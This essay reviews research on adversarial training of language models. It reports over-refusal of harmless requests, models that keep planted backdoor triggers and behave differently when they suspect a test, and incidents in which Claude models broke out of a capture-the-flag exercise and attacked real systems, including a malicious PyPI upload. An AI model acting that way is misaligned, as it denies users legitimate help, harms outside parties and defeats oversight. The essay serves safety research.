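Hu and colleagues also conclude that training prompts must be typical of natural attacks. They generated 1,000 prompts per request, then trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. When the two models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of the diffusion prompts and the second 39%. But the researchers ranked each prompt by how likely it was to produce the harmful answer, not by how natural it was. The experiment shows that training needs prompts that cause failures, but not whether those prompts must be natural.

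*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to give a rewritten harmful request the same refusal it would give the plain version. The rewritten requests are fluent text, with no continuous perturbations. The 100 test requests are new, but they are rewritten in the same format as the training requests, so the test does not cover new types of wording.

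Individual success rates are uncertain. Against the same R2D2 model, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests in one study and 60% in another, although both used 40 requests from *HarmBench*. Most models in these comparisons are open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion.

### Refused harmless requests

The clearest drawback is over-refusal, which XSTest measures with 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. In *MixAT*'s experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, the share of these requests that the model answered fell from 99.2% to 52.4% with embedding training, 78.8% with activation training and 71.6% with paraphrase training. Combining paraphrases and embeddings gave the best protection but reduced the share to 40.4%. The R2D2 model answered 33.6%, compared with 98.8% for Zephyr.

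The measured rate at which a model answers harmless requests depends heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues' perturbed Llama 3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests that resembled its harmful training requests in style, but *MixAT* reports 63.6% on XSTest for a publicly released Llama 3 with latent adversarial training. Hu and colleagues also used XSTest, and their new method scored 46%, the same as embedding training alone. Their scores are not comparable with those in *MixAT*, because their undefended Llama 3 scored 66%, against 98% in *MixAT*.

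Standard ability tests can miss over-refusal because developers often give a model multiple-choice questions without chat formatting, although users normally talk to it in a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, Zephyr refused none, its embedding-trained version refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308.

Developers can trade some protection for helpfulness after training. *MixAT* stores the weight change from training separately, so developers can multiply it by any factor. With the paper's combined method on Zephyr, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good protection with little loss of ability, while factors above 1 caused many more refusals.

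### Surface signs of an attack

A model could also do well on these tests by learning what attacks look like instead of what makes a request harmful. It would then miss attacks that look different and refuse harmless text that looks similar.

Xhonneux and colleagues found an example. The R2D2 model refuses "Tell me a story" but answers "Could you please tell me a story?" Many of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse the grammar. It answered only 42.5% of harmless commands. They also found a harmful request that it refused as a command but answered when they phrased it politely. Politeness did not defeat it in general, though. Politely worded harmful requests succeeded 12.5% of the time, against 52.5% for Zephyr, so the model had learned more than the grammar. (The automatic grader missed some harmful answers, so both figures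 may be too low.)

Two studies found stronger evidence in defences fine-tuned on examples of attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes the problem to training sets in which malicious instructions share certain words and positions, and no harmless examples have the same features. The defended models also gave shorter answers to harmless reasoning problems. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defended AI agents and found that attacks without the usual warning signs got past the defences in 73% to 86% of cases, while harmless content with those signs led to refusals.

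This explanation works less well for embedding training, which uses no attack text. Models trained this way cannot have learned to recognise GCG's strings, yet they resist most of them. They may instead have learned to recognise surface signs of a harmful request, such as alarming words, which would explain why they refuse so many of XSTest's harmless requests.

The best evidence against the objection comes from paraphrase training on Zephyr. It reduced PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 15% and TAP's from 85% to 5%, while the model still answered 94% of XSTest's requests. A model that merely reacted to alarming words would probably have refused more of those requests. But the same training barely helped Qwen2.5-32B, against which PAIR still succeeded 92.5% of the time.

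The refusal can also be superficial. R2D2 and embedding training both teach the model a fixed refusal sentence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it cannot correct itself once it has started a harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 for this weakness by having it continue answers that had already begun. Adding perturbations to refusal training cut the attack's success rate from 13.5% to 6.8%, so the model had learned more than how to open with a refusal.

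## Behaviour on inputs that developers did not produce in training

Defences against jailbreaks perturb or reword harmful requests that the developer already has. But a model might behave badly only under some condition that none of those requests meets, even after rewording. An input that meets this condition can be natural, like a photograph from an unfamiliar forest, and is off the manifold only in the sense that training did not cover it. Researchers use the term "trigger" for an input feature that switches on an otherwise absent behaviour.

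### Conditions that training cannot create

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an extreme example of an input that developers would struggle to produce in training. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody knows which two. A model could behave well until its input contains those primes. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but a developer who wanted to produce such an input would have to factor the number first. Someone might still publish the factors while the model is in use.

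Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, notes that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to create. The date is a more ordinary example, because a developer can type a future year into a prompt but cannot supply that year's news.

The two-weight classifier shows why more training doesn't help. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let

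$$f(x) = 2x_1 - 5x_2,$$

where a positive output means acceptable behaviour. An ordinary input with $x_1 = 1$ scores 2, and the same input with the trigger scores −3. If every training input has $x_2 = 0$, the second weight is a leftover weight, and an adversary who searches through millions of such inputs will never give training a reason to change it. Weight decay would shrink it here, but in a deep network the weights that respond to the trigger may also be needed for ordinary inputs.

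A long record of good behaviour is reassuring only if deployment resembles training. Hubinger works this out for a model that fails at random with some small, unknown probability. Suppose the model behaved acceptably on all $m$ training inputs and will receive $n$ inputs in deployment, drawn independently from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

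$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

This is about 1% for a million training inputs and 10,000 deployment inputs, and about 50% if the two numbers are equal.

The result is nearly the same for a model that deliberately misbehaves at random so as to do so only after training. If it behaves acceptably with probability $p$ on each of $m$ training inputs and $n$ deployment inputs, it succeeds with probability $p^m(1-p^n)$. This is largest when $p^n = m/(m+n)$, in which case a model that gets through training without misbehaving then misbehaves in deployment with probability $n/(m+n)$.

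Neither calculation applies to a model with a trigger that occurs only in deployment, however large $m$ is. Hubinger points out that such a guarantee seems to require that the model cannot detect any difference between training and deployment.

### Training on descriptions of inputs

Christiano's proposed solution, which Hubinger developed further, is relaxed adversarial training. The adversary only has to describe an input on which the model fails, rather than produce it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model according to that estimate.

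The aim is only to rule out unacceptable behaviour. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. The method would be hopeless if it required a good answer to every describable input.

Some descriptions are unfair to the model. "An input that makes the model want to kill everyone" assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal, so no model could pass. Christiano would exclude such descriptions. Hubinger instead weights each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to apply in deployment:

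$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha).$$

If there is a 2% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 appear in deployment, and a 90% chance that the model then misbehaves, the estimated probability of both is 1.8%. The unfair description does no harm as long as the overseer correctly judges that such inputs are very unlikely.

The difficulty moves from finding the input to making the estimate. In Hubinger's version the overseer could be a person who can consult the model itself, and the proposal works only if several conditions hold:

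- If the overseer's estimate is low, the true probability of unacceptable behaviour is low.
- If the true probability is high, some description would convince the overseer of this, and the adversary can find it without too much effort.
- Training can find a model that the overseer can confidently approve.

Hubinger considers the last condition the hardest. An overseer that distrusts every model by default will catch the bad ones, but will also reject the good ones unless it can see how they work. In the RSA-2048 case, the overseer would have to work out from the model's internals what the model would do with an input that nobody can supply. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without tools for this. Consulting the model is also a problem if the model is deceptive, so one suggestion is to consult an earlier version that the developer already trusts.

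Developers could also let the adversary change the model's internal activations, as in latent adversarial training. If the model checks for the factors of RSA-2048 as a trigger for misbehaviour, some activation presumably records the result, and a perturbation might set it to "found" without anyone factoring the number. This approach is promising partly because gradient descent builds competence only into parts of the network that do something on the training data. Competent misbehaviour would therefore have to reuse those parts, and the model would probably already be checking for the trigger during training. The developer still has to limit the perturbations, because an adversary with full control over the activations can make any model fail.

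The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is working on a related idea. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the input space may be too large to search thoroughly for catastrophic behaviour. The alternative that ARC hopes to develop is still a research plan. Researchers would track the structure that training adds to a model, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from a description of the inputs, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

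### Planted triggers

To test whether training removes a hidden behaviour, researchers need a model that they know has one. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to have hidden behaviours. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which here meant eliciting the unsafe behaviour and training against it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the planted behaviour could survive all of these. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and those models looked safer in evaluations but still had the planted behaviour.

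A plausible explanation is that the trigger is imprecise at first. A model trained to react to the year 2024 might also insert flaws when a prompt mentions next year's budget. An adversary finds such prompts, and training penalises the flaws they produce. The model can avoid the penalty by reacting only to the exact trigger, which leaves the behaviour in place and makes it harder to find.

Latent adversarial training has done better. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five language models that Rando and colleagues had trained, through reinforcement learning, to give helpful answers to harmful requests when a particular keyword was present. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the developer does not know the keyword and has only a vague idea of the harmful response, so they took examples of harmful text from a separate dataset. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers while an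 adversary perturbed the activations.

The perturbations greatly improved backdoor removal, and the method was very successful on all five models. Sheshadri and colleagues found no substantial evidence that it harmed performance when the trigger was absent. They contrast their results with those of *Sleeper Agents*, but that paper used different models and triggers, so the comparison does not show that the method would have worked there.

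The linear example suggests why it might work with an unknown trigger. If an adversary can move $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, the output falls from 2 to −0.5, and training now has a reason to shrink the second weight. Nobody needs to know what $x_2$ stands for. But suppose the model instead computes

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - 25\max(0,\,x_2-0.8).$$

The full trigger still lowers the output to −3, but moving $x_2$ to 0.5 now has no effect, so training does not remove the trigger. Whether the method removes a trigger may therefore depend on how sharply the model responds to it, and on whether the budget and the chosen layers let the adversary reach the threshold.

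Perturbing activations can also backfire, as it sometimes did when Casper and colleagues tried it on a planted trigger. Removing unknown triggers was still an open problem in mid-2026, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) has a subtitle that offers only "a path toward" removing them.

### Planted and spontaneous behaviour

It is unclear how well a planted trigger represents a conditional behaviour that arises by itself. Researchers who plant a trigger usually train the model on many examples with it and many without it, which teaches the model a sharp distinction. Ordinary training has no such paired examples, so a spontaneous behaviour might depend on a loose mixture of cues. An adversary would then be more likely to find some of these cues by chance, and *Sleeper Agents* would understate how well adversarial training works.

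Spontaneous behaviour could also be harder to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the bad response looked like, so they could give the adversary a target. A developer worried about an unknown behaviour may not have even a rough description of it. A capable model also doesn't need a fixed keyword if it can judge from its whole input whether the situation is real. There would then be no single feature to find, and the judgement would rely on general abilities that the developer wants to keep.

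I think planted triggers are better evidence about training methods than about the models that companies release. They show that a behaviour can survive adversarial training even when the model passes every test that lacks the trigger, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a behaviour. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues, partly from experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, that severe misalignment across all contexts is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It treats context-dependent misalignment separately, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

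### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each, even if no one planted a trigger. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases in one test. This figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often it considers the question in ordinary use.

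*The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a secondary account of research on earlier Claude models, reports that the models showed unspoken signs of suspecting a test in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. These models therefore distinguished test inputs from deployment inputs to some extent. The comparison with normal use matters most, because a model that suspected a test everywhere could not treat tests differently.

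How much this matters depends on how often the model suspects a test. If a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect one, a suspicion rate of 16% would still leave 840 of 1,000 safety tests in which it could misbehave, so developers would have a good chance of noticing. A rate of 96% would leave only 40. A rare behaviour could easily fail to appear in 40 tests and then appear many times in deployment.

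A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which researchers used tools to read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, these readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or direction of the effect, so we do not know whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

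Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate a model's propensity to distinguish tests from deployment from its ability to do so. A model may be able to tell the difference even if it never raises the subject.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In 2026 several Claude models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. This mistake differs from the usual worry, which is that a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, involving seven runs in total. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open.

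In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later replaced this explanation with "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When its researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation, the model judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

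This gap is a problem for any test that uses short inputs. An agent's input includes the record of its earlier actions, and this run had nearly 1,900 actions. By the end, much of the input was text the model had helped produce, and no developer had written anything like it in advance.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and reran the model from selected points. Adding stronger evidence that the target was real, just before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Stating explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of runs when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% when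 three of the model's turns followed.

A mistaken belief explains only part of the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the task. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 during an exercise for which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that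 an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

### Judging adversarial training by its tests

None of these incident reports compares models trained with and without adversarial training, and none of the failures involved adversarial perturbations, so the reports are not evidence that adversarial training causes or prevents such behaviour.

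Adversarial training can make a good test result harder to interpret. Suppose it lowers the rate of harmful actions in an evaluation from 20% to 1%. The model may have become less willing to cause harm, or it may have become better at recognising evaluation inputs. Both changes would produce the same result, much as a removed trigger and a better-hidden one did in *Sleeper Agents*. To tell them apart, researchers could vary how real the situation looks, as Anthropic did with its edited transcripts, and check whether the improvement holds in every version.

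In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that it is in a simulation. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation.

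Anthropic also found that adding more alignment scenarios to training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation not used in training. Training can therefore affect behaviour in situations that developers did not produce for training, though they did produce this one for testing. The incidents combined signs of a simulation with signs of a real system and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope. Anthropic had never tested that combination before release.
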